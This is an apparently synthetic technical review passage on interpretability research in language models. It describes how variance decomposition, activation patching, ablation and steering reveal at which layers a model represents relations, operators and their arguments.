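The interaction can be the largest of the three terms. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, used a two-by-two design in three small models, GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts stated the colours of two people (Lina is red, Niko is blue) and then asked about one of them. The two factors were the two people's colours, so the interaction reflected whether the colours matched. It accounted for 9% to 22% of the variance at a shallow layer, 49% to 82% at half depth and 42% to 69% at a deep layer, depending on the model. In a comparison task on grammatical number, it stayed below 10% at all three depths. Shu measured attention's output before it was added to the residual stream, so the rise can't be a leftover from earlier layers.

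For a prompt like "The opposite of hot is", one likely source of interaction is the answer, "cold", which depends on the relation and the argument together. Suppose a late layer represents only the answers, and the vectors for different answers are equally long and at right angles to one another. With $m$ relations and $n$ arguments, the relation's share of the variance is then $(m-1)/(mn-1)$, the argument's is $(n-1)/(mn-1)$, and the interaction accounts for the rest. For 3 relations and 50 arguments, the shares are 1.3%, 33% and 66%. The relation's share can therefore drop sharply towards the end of a model just because the late layers represent the answer.

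Random noise gives the same proportions on average, so these figures are a useful baseline. In this design, a 33% share for the argument would not be evidence of an effect, but a 10% share for the relation would be well above what noise produces.

Noise is a particular problem for the interaction, which is a remainder and so absorbs any error that the averages leave behind. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Everyone Was Right*, a study of words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "walk". They split at least ten occurrences of each word in each class into two halves, estimated each effect in both halves, and took the inner product of the two estimates instead of squaring one. Errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average, while a real effect appears in both. In simulated data with a true interaction share of 0.10, the method recovered 0.1001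 even when the noise variance was fifty times the variance between words and classes. A design with a single prompt for each combination would need several paraphrases of each prompt to use this correction.

In six language models, the interaction between word and class accounted for under 1% of activation variance at the embedding layer and 10% to 25% by the last layer. This makes sense because whether "walk" is a noun depends on the surrounding words, which the model has not yet processed at the embedding layer.

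### From position and context to task and token

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied the idea to transformers early on, but divided activations by position in the text and did not consider relations. They averaged over many passages to get a vector for each position, averaged over positions to get a vector for each passage, and treated the rest as a residual. The position vectors formed a smooth, often spiral curve and were nearly perpendicular to the passage vectors, which clustered by topic. They noted that the method resembles a two-way ANOVA. Their residual combined the interaction between position and passage with every other influence on the activation, including the word at that position.

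In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) chose factors much closer to the question of relations. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences from three hidden tasks, which the model had to infer from the sequence. In one experiment, each task was a loaded six-sided die, and the sequence listed its rolls. In another, each task was a Markov chain over six tokens, which is a table of probabilities for the next token given the current one. They measured how much of the variance in the hidden state was explained by the task and the current token together.

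By the end of a long sequence, the two factors explained nearly all of the activation variance. In the six-layer Markov model, they left 7% unexplained at layer 1 and 0.5% at layer 5, the last layer counting from zero. For the dice, the unexplained share was never above 2.5% and fell to 0.4%. In a third experiment, on linear regression, it was between 4% and 8% at the reported layers.

The interaction between the task and the current token suggests that the last layer does not represent the task best. In the Markov model, the interaction made up less than 2% of the explained variance through layer 2, then 13%, 42% and 51% in the last three layers. In the dice model it never exceeded 1.3%. The models probably differ because the next roll of a die depends only on which die it is, whereas the next token of a Markov chain depends jointly on the task and the current token. A layer that holds the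 prediction must therefore show an interaction in the Markov model but need not in the dice model.

Yan and colleagues tested this in the Markov model by adding the model's output scores as a third factor. For each factor, they took the variance that the other two left unexplained and calculated what fraction of it the factor could explain. These fractions overlap, so unlike variance shares they don't sum to one. The task label explained 3% to 5% in the first two layers, about 70% in layers 2 and 3, and 42% in the last layer. The fraction for the output scores rose from about 5% to 86%. The task was most distinct in the middle of the network, and towards the end the activations increasingly reflected the prediction instead.

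Results from three synthetic tasks in a six-layer network may not hold for relations like "opposite of" in a commercial model. Yan and colleagues ran a related check on 12 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 12 word tasks that included antonyms and English-to-French translation. They measured the fraction of the hidden state that lies in the space spanned by the tasks' average vectors. This fraction peaked at middle depth in every model except Gemma-3-4B.

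The method also depends on choosing the right factors. When the small transformers had to track a string of brackets hidden among other tokens, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variance at positions where a bracket had to match one much earlier. The model's state was organised around the whole bracket sequence, which was not one of the factors.

### Functions and programming languages

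The function a program computes, such as the sum of a number's digits, is close to an operator. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) had full-size models write 20 programs in each of ten programming languages. They then split the variance in the activations at every layer between the function and the language. The function accounted for more of the variance in the middle layers, while the language accounted for more in the layers before and after.

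The order is plausible because the prompt names the language, the model then has to work out the computation, and the output has to follow the language's syntax. But there were 20 functions and ten languages, so by the baseline above, pure noise would give functions 9.5% of the variance and languages 4.5%. That imbalance could shift the layers at which the curves cross, but it can't explain why the order reverses twice.

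Christensen and colleagues included Pythia-6.9b as a control because it was trained on little code. It showed signs of the same rise in the middle layers, but language dominated its variance throughout. This helps address the concern that the function effect only reflects the words of the task description. If the descriptions alone produced the pattern, the control should have shown it just as clearly. However, this is a single control, and it differs from the main models (two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B) in age, size and architecture as well as in exposure to code.

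The researchers also intervened on these models, but the interventions can't confirm that the middle layers hold the function. Each edit changed the stored keys and values, the vectors that attention reads from earlier positions, across many layers at once. No experiment edited the layers one at a time, so the results contain no information about depth. Christensen and colleagues say that different factors could form at different depths and that no single layer needs to hold them all.

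The interventions test whether the function and language effects add up. If the activation is roughly the sum of the two, then the difference between "digit sum" and "digit product", calculated from other languages, should also turn one into the other in Java. It mostly did, and the resulting programs passed their unit tests. It failed in the Pythia control. A harder test transferred modifications, such as squaring the result, to functions, languages and wordings not used in the calculation. This succeeded in 48 of 160 cases for Gemma-4-31B and 88 of 160 for Qwen3.6-27B, and none of the control edits produced the right program.

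Some of the partial failures look like interactions. When the researchers took the state for "use iteration" from Haskell and added it to a Java prompt, the model wrote valid Java in a Haskell-like style. A direct request for iteration produced an ordinary loop, so the vector for iteration evidently included something specific to iteration in Haskell.

### Comparing shares across layers and models

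A variance share is a fraction, so multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten doesn't change it. This is useful because Song and Zhong found that the average length of the vectors grows more than a hundredfold over the layers of GPT-2. But it doesn't solve the problem of components growing at different rates. If layer 6 writes "opposite of" into the residual stream and later layers add only information about the argument and the answer, the relation's share falls from layer 7 onwards, even though the relation's component is as large as before. A peak in the share shows where the relation is large compared with everything else, which may not be where the model computes or uses it. Plotting each effect's sum of squares next to its share would show which effects had changed.

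In early layers, by contrast, the total variance may be too small for the shares to be informative. If all the prompts end in "is" and are equally long, the last token has zero variance at layer 0, so the shares are undefined. After the first layer or two there is some variance, but a relation that accounts for 40% of a tiny total may still account for very little in absolute terms. If the prompts differ in length, the differences in position will produce variance in models that add position vectors to the embeddings.

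How the data are prepared also affects the result. A few coordinates of a transformer's activations typically have far larger means and variances than the rest, and can dominate the calculation. Houghton and colleagues therefore divided every coordinate by its standard deviation. In the two-by-two example, this would change shares of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6 to 1/3 each, and the shares would also be 1/3 each after the argument effect had doubled. Either method is acceptable, but shares calculated with this scaling can't be compared with shares calculated without it.

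Shares of variance also can't be compared if they are fractions of different totals. In Houghton and colleagues' data, the class effect at the last layer was 4% to 8% of the variance among the averages for nouns and verbs. It was 1% to 3% of the variance among individual tokens across the study, because most of that variance came from the sentences around the words.

Comparisons between models have given mixed results. Song and Zhong measured the size of the position component relative to the whole and found 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2 on the same collection of web text. If prompts varied in length, a relation represented equally strongly in both models would therefore account for a smaller share of the variance in GPT-2. By contrast, Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found fairly stable shares near the last layer of 14 models spanning a hundredfold range of sizes.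 Abrahao sorted the activations by the next token and grouped those tokens into ten categories. Differences between categories accounted for 4% to 12% of the variance in 13 of the models, and variation among contexts with the same next token accounted for 79% to 91%. In GPT-2 XL the category share was 28%, apparently because the category averages lay almost along one line. In an earlier version of the work, a measure that was not a pure ratio produced a trend with model size that turned out to be an artefact.

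The same caution applies to comparisons over training. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports an ANOVA on the log-probabilities of correct answers, with the fact and the type of question as factors. Question type's share of the variance fell from 0.84 early in training to 0.03 in the final model, while the shares of the other terms rose. The shares alone don't show how much of the fall came from a weaker effect of question type and how much from larger effects of the other terms.

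### When a small share matters

A relation that accounts for 1% of the variance can still decide the output if later layers apply large weights to it. In the two-by-two example, a neuron with weights (10, 0, 0) receives an input of 10 for "opposite of" and −10 for "synonym of", however large the argument effect is.

However, most transformers normalise the vector before each block processes it, so a larger argument effect does shrink the relation's contribution. In the example, the relation's part of the normalised vector would fall from $\sqrt{1/6}$, or 0.41, to $\sqrt{1/18}$, or 0.24. This drop is proportionally much smaller than the drop in the share, and larger weights could compensate for it.

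A main effect's share of the variance can miss information that the activations contain. Houghton and colleagues removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, which removed the whole class effect. A probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses 90% of the time in one model and 94% in another, where chance was 50%. The information was in the interaction between word and class, which differed from word to word. A relation such as "opposite of" could likewise have only a small effect common to all arguments and still be clearly detectable in the activations for each one.

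Abrahao's figures support the same conclusion for a model's predictions. About 60% of the prediction loss came from choosing the right token within a category, and the remaining 40% or so came from choosing the category. Yet the distinction between categories accounted for no more than 12% of the activation variance in nearly every model.

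## What swapping and removing activations shows

Probe accuracy and variance share describe an activation but don't show whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activation during a run and see whether the output changes. They can remove part of the activation, cut the link that carries it from one word to another, or replace it with the activation from another prompt.

### How activation patching works

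Take two prompts that differ only in the relation: "The opposite of hot is", which a model completes with "cold", and "The synonym of hot is", which it completes with "warm". They need the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Activation patching then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the "opposite" prompt and store its activations. This is the clean run.
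2. Run it on the "synonym" prompt. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run it on the "synonym" prompt again, but at one layer and one position overwrite the activation with the stored one. The layers above carry on from this mixture as usual.

In each run the researcher records the logit of "cold" minus the logit of "warm". The recovery score is the fraction of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

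$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. Repeating the patched run at every layer gives the recovery for each layer at that position.

A recovery of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the relation is at that spot. In this example, "cold" becomes the more likely of the two words once the difference passes zero, at a recovery of only 1/3. A study that counts changed answers can therefore report an earlier layer than one that requires a recovery of 0.8. The score also leaves out every word except the two being compared.

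Both ends of the profile are fixed. At layer 0 the prompts differ only at the relation word, so a patch there turns one prompt into the other and recovery is 1, while a patch at "is" changes nothing. After the last layer the reverse is true, because the model predicts from the last token, "is", alone. Only the layers where one curve falls and the other rises are informative. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) explain how to interpret these layers in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* If a patch at the relation word still works at layer 10, either the information has not yet left that word, or later layers still copy it from there to the last token. If a patch at the last token already works at layer 10, that token has all the information it needs from the relation word. Where both curves are low, the information is somewhere else, for instance at "hot", or only part of it has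 moved.

### A whole state, one component or one link

Overwriting the residual stream at layer 10 replaces everything the first ten layers have written at that position. A researcher can instead replace only the output of layer 10's attention or MLP. Suppose attention in layer 10 copies "opposite of" to the last token. Patching the whole state at that token then works at layer 10 and every later layer, which shows by which layer the relation is present. Patching the attention output works only at layer 10, so it identifies the layer that added the relation. But if five layers each add a fifth of the relation, patching any one layer's output will have little effect.

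Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, patched activations in Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 80 layers. They used pairs of arithmetic word problems that differed only in their numbers, and patched the position just before the answer. When they patched the whole state, recovery jumped from 0.12 at layer 39 to 0.48 at layer 40. When they patched only the attention output, recovery reached 0.32 at layer 40 and fell back to zero immediately afterwards. Patching the MLP output had almost no effect until the late layers that compute the result. In this model, then, attention in layer 40 brings much of the information about the numbers to the position just before the answer.

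Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero or with its average, so it needs no second prompt. It can show that a component matters, but not what the component contains.

Attention knockout leaves the activations alone and cuts a connection. An attention head gives each earlier position $c$ a score $s_c$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$w_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}}}$$

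Setting one attention score to minus infinity makes that weight zero, so the head can't read from that position, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to one. Geva and colleagues, whose results with this method appeared earlier, point out that it tests where information moves, not where it is stored. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at once, since if they had blocked only one, the next layer could have carried the same information. However, a window of nine layers can't locate a transfer more precisely than that. The method also cuts only the direct link, so the relation could still travel from "opposite" to "of" and from there to the last token.

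### From the relation word to the last token

In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) swapped activations between prompts that express cause and prompts that express contrast. In "He slept well last night, so he was ___ to run this morning", the model has to choose "able" or "unable". Replacing "so" with "yet" turns the cause into a contrast and reverses the right answer. In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, swapping the activation at "so" or "yet" changed the answer in the early-to-middle layers but not in higher ones. Swapping the activation at the last token had little effect in the lower layers, but the answer flipped at around layer 15. Patching attention outputs had an effect, while patching MLP outputs had almost none. This would make sense if the decisive step is attention copying information from the connective to the last token.

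A patch at "so" or "yet" fails once the last token has stopped reading from that word, whatever the higher layers are doing at the last token. So when late patches at these words fail, it doesn't follow that the higher layers mostly pass on a decision made lower down, although Bhattacharyya and Wein interpret the failure of late patches this way.

It is also unclear whether a patch at the last token transfers the relation or the answer, because two prompts that differ only in their relation usually differ in their answer too. At layer 15, the last token may encode "contrast" or already encode "unable". The connecting word may also encode the answer, since by the time the model processes "so" it has already processed "He slept well last night", from which "able" follows. Probes on attention heads at that position predicted the answer, most accurately in layers 8 to 16. The researchers included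 sentences that pair the words the other way ("She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team"), which keeps the model from simply matching "so" with "able" but doesn't separate the relation from the answer.

Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Relation Also Knows* (2025), corrupted the relation differently, by adding random noise to the embeddings of its tokens. They then restored one attention or MLP output at a time. Researchers also use this procedure, called causal tracing, to guide edits to a model's weights. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring one output at the last token of the relation raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.23 percentage points. At every other position, the average increase was 0.06 points or less. The MLP outputs that mattered were in the early through middle-late layers.

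The result doesn't show whether the effect belongs to the relation word or to the position where the model makes its prediction, because in a prompt such as "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the last token of the relation is also the last token of the prompt. This overlap may also explain why MLPs matter here but barely did for "so" and "yet". When the researchers applied the logit lens to this position, typical answers for the relation filled a growing share of the top 50 tokens until layer 36 of 48. Blocking the MLPs reduced the number of these answers much more than blocking attention did. The MLPs may therefore be adding candidate answers after the relation has reached this position, rather than representing the relation.

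### Telling the relation from the answer

Researchers can separate the relation from the answer by varying the argument as well. Suppose a researcher takes the last token's state from a prompt about the capital of France and patches it into a prompt about the currency of Japan. If the model outputs "yen", the patch had no effect. If it outputs "Paris", the patch carried over the complete answer, and if it outputs "Tokyo", the patch carried over only the relation.

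*Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* applies this design to Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. The researchers transplanted the last token's states from layer 1 up to some end layer. Only the topmost of these states affects the prediction, because no later position attends to the others. The table gives the range of accuracies over ten relations, such as a country's capital and an athlete's sport.

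| End layer of the transplant | New relation, old argument ("Tokyo") | Complete answer carried over ("Paris") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 2–8% | 0% |
| 9–17 | 82–91% | 3–9% |
| 18–32 | 2–6% | 87–98% |

In a stretch of layers around the middle of the model, the last token's state works as a relation without an argument. When the researchers inserted this state after a prompt that names no relation, such as "Given France,", the model's accuracy was close to its accuracy on the full question for most relations, though not for a few hard ones such as the constellation of a star.

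A second experiment in the same work puts the start of this stretch earlier. When the researchers added noise to the relation's tokens and then restored one state at the last token, the restoration had an effect from about layer 4. When they added noise to the argument's tokens instead, it helped only from about layer 16. So the last token already carries some information about the relation in layers 5 to 8, even though a transplant there almost never changes the answer as intended. Early transplants probably fail so often because the later layers still read the old relation from the words of the prompt. In the noise experiment those words contained no usable relation, so nothing overrode the restored state.

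Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, found the same sequence much more widely. They patched 18 models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 sets of tasks in which the model has to pick an item out of a text. A typical prompt tells a short story and asks "What is the city of the story?" The question is the operator and the story is its argument. In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, patching the last token's activation from one prompt into a second changed nothing at layers before 13. With the patch at layer 15 or 16, the model answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story, as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. With the patch after layer 27, it mostly gave the first prompt's answer.

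Of the 106 combinations of model and task that Variengien and Winsor tested, 98 showed this pattern. In Llama 2 70B, the patch that best transferred the question lay between layers 39 and 43 for every task, about halfway up. The patch also worked between prompts that put the question before the story and prompts that put it after, so the state contains more than the surface form of the text. In Pythia-2.8b, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model works out much of the question earlier, at the question's tokens, rather than in a single layer, and that the jump marks the result reaching the last token.

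The division holds for whole layers but not for individual attention heads. One group of heads in Pythia-2.8b retrieved the city from the story only if it was a particular city, such as Cusco. Patching the whole layer was still useful when a text contained a misleading passage. Pythia-12b answered only 15.5% of questions correctly on such texts, and patching in the last token's state from a prompt without such a passage raised this to 97.5%.

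Even this design can't identify which variable in the state produced the answer. The model might store the question about the city as a relation between a story and its setting, or just as an expectation that the next word is a place name. Either would pick out the right word in a story with one city, and patching the whole state transfers both. Capitals and currencies raise the same problem. Opposites and synonyms would be a harder test, because a word's opposite and its synonym are usually the same kind of word.

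The relation also doesn't always affect the last token before the argument does. For past tenses and comparatives, *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* reports that the argument affects the last token from the first layer, while the effect of the relation builds up gradually. The same may be true of "opposite of", which also links one word to another. Word order may matter too. Most of the prompts in that work put the argument first ("Given France, the capital of this country is"). When the relation came first, as it does in "The opposite of hot is", it still reached the last token before the argument, but the gap was much smaller. Using knockout, Geva and colleagues found that the relation reached the last token before the argument in either word order.

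### Relations that the model has to infer

In these prompts, a word or phrase indicates the relation, but to complete an analogy such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", the model has to infer "author of" from the first pair and apply it to the second. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 500 analogies that each model completed correctly and 500 that it got wrong. They kept only analogies for which the model recalled both facts correctly when the prompt named the relation, so missing facts can't explain the errors.

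They first stopped the last token from attending to one earlier item at a time. Blocking attention to "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle-to-upper layers did the most damage, and the effect for "Jane Austen" came in slightly earlier layers. Blocking "*Persuasion*" made little difference. This fits the idea that the relation forms at "Jane Austen", the first position with access to both members of the pair.

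To find out what these positions contained, the researchers copied the activations into another prompt, which led the model to describe the content in words. The model described facts about the individual items in both successful and failed cases, but it described the relation much less often in the failed cases.

A missing relation explains only some of the errors, though. When Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair with one from a correctly solved analogy with the same relation, the models corrected 32% to 38% of their wrong answers. Copying the activation at the second item ("Jane Austen") into the position of "as" corrected 26% to 38% of the answers that were still wrong. In these cases the model had apparently formed the relation but had not carried it to the position where it was needed. Copying worked best when the activation came from the lower half of the network and was inserted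 in an early layer, which left many layers to use it. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best combination of source and target layers, and the tests covered only three relations.

Curth and colleagues used family stories to test whether a model needs more layers when it has to combine several relations. In a short story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The longest stories they used for ordinary pretrained models had ten links. They changed one relation in the story, for instance from "brother" to "father", and patched the original activation back in.

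In longer stories, patches at the changed word generally stopped working at an earlier layer, so the information left that word sooner. In stories about brothers and sisters only, patches at the last token also began to work earlier, which would mean that the process had shifted to earlier layers without necessarily taking up more of them. In stories with more varied relations, the information again left the changed word earlier but didn't reach the last token earlier, so longer chains do seem to occupy more layers there. The logit lens gives some support for this, because in several of the larger models the answers to short stories began to appear a few layers before the answers to long ones.

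This evidence is modest because each setting had at most 30 stories for patching, and the researchers included stories whether or not the model's answers were right, as long as changing the relation changed the answers. The effect was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models that they had trained further on the task. In longer stories, these models started mixing information between positions earlier and finished later.

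### How the choice of contrast changes the layer

Patching can reveal only the effects of what differs between two prompts, so different kinds of prompt pairs can point to different layers for what looks like the same question. Qu and Gomes show this within a single model. Besides pairs of problems with different numbers, they used pairs in which one problem needed an extra arithmetic step. They added a harmless clause to the simpler problem so that both were the same length.

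Researchers first overwrote the activations at every token of the harder problem with those from the simpler one, then let the model write out its reasoning. Before layer 22, the swap scored 1.00, and the model responded as if it had been given the simpler problem. By layer 36, the score had dropped to 0.21. Evidently, information about which operations to perform moves from the problem's tokens to later tokens between these layers. When the two problems differed only in their numbers, the score was still 0.62 at layer 39 and fell to 0.26 at layer 40.

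The operations correspond to an operator and the numbers to its arguments. The operator again transfers first, at layer 36 (normalised depth 0.45), and the arguments transfer at layer 40 (0.50). A researcher who used only the second contrast would have identified layer 40 and missed the earlier transfer.

Patching a different position with the same contrast gives another profile across layers. Qu and Gomes appended the same worked solution to both problems. The solution was complete for the simpler problem but lacked a step for the harder one. They patched only the last token of this solution and measured whether the model went straight to its answer. The score rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36. They interpret this as the completion of a plan of operations. It could also be something simpler, such as a signal that a step is missing, because the patch replaced the whole state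 and the measurement only recorded whether the model answered immediately.

The direction of the patch can matter. In the models that Curth and colleagues had trained on family stories, restoring "brother" in a story that said "uncle" worked much less well than restoring "uncle" in a story that said "brother". The trained models paid more attention to "uncle", which changes the answer more often, and had already copied it to later positions, so overwriting one activation left those copies in place. Testing only one direction would have been misleading about how much the original position mattered.

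### Removing a relation

Copies are an even greater problem for ablation. Suppose a researcher removes "opposite of" from the last token at layer 10. If attention in layer 12 copies the relation from the relation word again, the answer will still be "cold", even though the last token may have been using the relation at layer 10. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a layer doesn't matter. The studies discussed here don't measure how often later layers replace what an ablation removes.

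One remedy is to ablate many layers together, though this gives a less exact location. Qu and Gomes chose 297 attention heads in layers 23 to 36, where their patches had located the planning of operations. Switching off these heads reduced accuracy on problems the model had solved from 100% to 2%, while switching off 297 random heads elsewhere left it at 98%. Annotators who didn't know which heads were off judged that 91% of a sample of failures had the expected errors, wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% for the random heads.

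This is strong evidence that the band matters for choosing operations, but weaker evidence that these particular heads do, because the randomly chosen heads all came from outside the band. The 297 heads are about a third of those in the 14 layers, and removing a different third might also have done serious harm.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, removed relations more selectively. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma-2-2B, they linked features in neighbouring layers that became active on the same tokens, and picked out groups that seemed to represent one relation or one argument. Removing the group for a translation language made the model repeat the English word. When they removed the prompt's relation and amplified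 another, the model often used the amplified one. For example, when asked for the French word for "love", it gave the Spanish or German word.

The switch succeeded in 93% of cases for facts about countries and 98% for translations, but only 23% for changes to verbs. The groups for arguments mostly began in the first layer, while those for relations lay mainly in the last quarter to half of the network, later than the patching results suggest.

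The features may explain the difference. Deng and colleagues observe that their groups for countries and translations work by promoting a class of answers, such as currencies or Spanish words. Such a feature is useful near the output, well after the last token has received the relation. It would also help little with opposites, which don't form a class. The results for verbs largely agree. When the researchers changed only the relation, the model never switched to giving an opposite, a synonym or a past tense, though it occasionally gave a synonym when they changed the verb as well. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads capture such relations better, which would fit the heads whose weights turn "hot" into "cold".

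## Studies that apply several measurements to the same relation

Most of the studies so far used one or two kinds of measurement, each on its own models and prompts. When two of them report different layers, the difference could come from the measurement, the model, the relation or the token position. Four studies from 2026 help separate these causes because each applies more than one measurement to the same kind of relation. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* is the most thorough. It uses variance shares, ablation and steering to study one inferred relation at every layer of the same model.

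### An offset that the model has to infer

A typical prompt in that study mentions a conference scheduled between January 13 and March 13, then gives May 13 as the start of an equally long period and stops just before the end month. The correct continuation is "July". If the three given months are A, B and C, the offset B − A, here two months, is the operator, C is its argument, and the answer is C + B − A, counting around the year. The prompt contains no word for the offset, so the model has to infer it from the first two months.

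The researchers ran all 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations of months, in ten versions with different names, dates and words for the event. They recorded the last token's activation after each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, which they number from 0 to 31. The task was fairly hard for the model. On prompts with three different months, its top prediction was right 62% of the time, and the right month was among its top three predictions 85% of the time. The main results use the top-three score, for which guessing among the twelve months would give 25%.

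With three factors, the analysis of variance splits each activation into eight terms:

$$h(A,B,C) = \mu + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_{AB} + h_{BC} + h_{CA} + h_{ABC}$$

The terms follow the two-factor pattern, so $h_{AB}$ is the interaction between A and B, averaged over C, and the three-way term $h_{ABC}$ is the remainder.

Because the months form a cycle, the offset and the answer end up in different terms. For any fixed A, the offset takes each of its twelve values exactly once as B runs through the year. Anything that depends only on the offset therefore averages out of $h_A$ and $h_B$ and can appear only in $h_{AB}$. The answer takes every value once when any two months are fixed and the third varies, so anything that depends only on the answer can appear only in $h_{ABC}$. The relation is therefore an interaction in this design, whereas in a design that names "opposite of" in the prompt, it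 is a factor with its own main effect.

The converse doesn't hold. The A–B term could contain other facts about the pair, for instance that both months are in summer. The researchers therefore use two measures. The energy fraction is the variance share of a term. The mode fraction is the part of a term that depends only on the offset or, for the three-way term, only on the answer. They define it with a Fourier transform and prove that a simpler calculation gives the same number. Let $g$ be the offset and $\bar h_g$ the average of $h_{AB}$ over the twelve pairs with that offset. Then

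$$\text{mode fraction of } h_{AB} = \frac{\frac{1}{12}\sum_g \|\bar h_g\|^2}{\frac{1}{144}\sum_{A,B}\|h_{AB}\|^2}$$

The mode fraction is 1 if, for each offset, all pairs of months that far apart share one vector. For example, January–March and February–April would share a vector because both pairs are two months apart. Random vectors would give about 0.09, because an A–B interaction has 11 × 11 degrees of freedom and the offset uses 11 of them. For the three-way term, they would give 11/1,331, or about 0.008. The mode fraction does not measure a term's size, and even a very small term can have a mode fraction of 1.

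The main analysis excluded cases in which two of the months were the same. At layer 15, the A–B vector had an average length of 7.4 when A and B were the same month, compared with 2.3 to 5.9 for the other offsets, so these cases would have dominated the results.

### The offset gives way to the answer

The A–B term's share of the variance peaked at layer 15 and began to fall at about layers 17 to 18, where the three-way term's share rose steeply. The three-way term's mode fraction also jumped at that depth, so the term came to depend on the answer just as it became large.

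To test whether the model uses these terms, the researchers subtracted one term from the last token's activation at one layer, then let the model finish its run. Removing the A–B term hurt performance most at layers 15 to 17. Removing the three-way term had little effect before those layers but lowered accuracy sharply after layer 17.

They also did the opposite and kept only the mean and one term. When that term was A–B, the model performed about as well as normal until around layer 17. The remaining activation contains nothing about C, which the model needs to answer, so later layers must get C from elsewhere in the prompt. As in the patching studies with questions and facts, the operator reaches the last token in usable form before the argument is needed there.

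Keeping only the mean, which removes all information about individual months, shows how much the model can rebuild after an intervention. Performance held up until about layer 14, so up to that depth the later layers can replace everything an ablation removes. Layer 15 is therefore roughly where the model can no longer make up for losing the offset, which may have started to arrive earlier.

Another experiment connects the two stages. When the researchers removed the A–B term at layer 15 and recalculated all the terms in the layers above, the three-way term no longer rose at layer 18. It became somewhat more regular later, but its share of the variance stayed far below normal. The model evidently builds the answer from the offset. The study also cites Feucht and colleagues, who found a small set of MLP neurons at layer 18 of the same model that take part in arithmetic on cyclic concepts.

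Keeping only the mean and the three-way term after layer 17 gave higher accuracy than leaving the model unchanged. The researchers suggest that the other interactions interfere with the answer in the last few layers. The experiment doesn't isolate these interactions, though, because it also removes the separate effects of A, B and C. Those effects could include a tendency to repeat a month from the prompt, which would also cause errors.

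### Steering the offset and steering the answer

The ablations leave open whether the model uses the part of the A–B term that encodes the offset or something else about the pair. The researchers tested this by adding $k$ months to the offset:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar h_{g+k} - \bar h_g)$$

With $k = 4$, an offset of two months becomes six, and the answer in the example should move from July to November. Every combination of months occurs equally often, so this vector equals the difference between the average activations for two offsets. The result is therefore relevant to the usual method of constructing steering vectors. Unusually, the researchers subtract the vector for the prompt's actual offset, so they need to know that offset in advance.

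At the natural strength, $\alpha = 1$, steering the offset began to work at layers 14 to 15, worked best at layers 15 to 17 and then weakened. Steering the answer, with vectors from the three-way term, began to work at layer 18. The researchers measured success by how far the target month's logit rose relative to the third-highest logit among the other months. They also varied $\alpha$ at layer 15 for the offset and layer 22 for the answer. Both effects changed smoothly, so the pattern is probably not an artifact of setting $\alpha = 1$.

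Variance share, ablation and steering thus agree to within about two layers on where the offset matters, at a normalised depth of roughly 0.5. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the three measurements were independent. Variance share measures the size of the offset vector, ablation removes that vector, and steering adds averages of it, so both interventions are larger where the vector is larger.

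The mode fraction does not follow the other measures. From the early layers to the end of the model, the A–B term depended strongly on the offset, even many layers after steering the offset had lost most of its effect. A researcher who looked only for a clean representation of "two months later" could have chosen layer 25, where steering did very little.

### Regular terms that the model doesn't need

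The B–C and C–A terms were also highly regular, depending mostly on the differences C − B and A − C, but removing either barely changed accuracy at any layer. The C–A result is more informative because the answer can also be written as B + (C − A), so a model could compute the distance from January to May and apply it to March. The activations contained the information needed for this method, but the model didn't use it.

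A term's size gives some indication of whether the model uses it. At layer 15, in one version of the prompt, the average lengths for different months were 0.9 to 1.9 for the B–C term and 1.2 to 3.2 for C–A, compared with 2.3 to 5.9 for A–B. But nobody could have said beforehand how small a term has to be for the model not to use it.

Control prompts suggest that having two months in the same prompt is enough to produce the unused regularity. One control mentioned A and B but asked only for the month after C. Another listed three talks and asked for the month of the second. Neither task requires a difference between months, but the pairwise terms could still have high mode fractions, with small variance shares. The three-way term stayed close to zero on both measures in these controls and in a third that replaced the months with fruits, so its dependence on the answer requires the task and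 doesn't come from the words alone.

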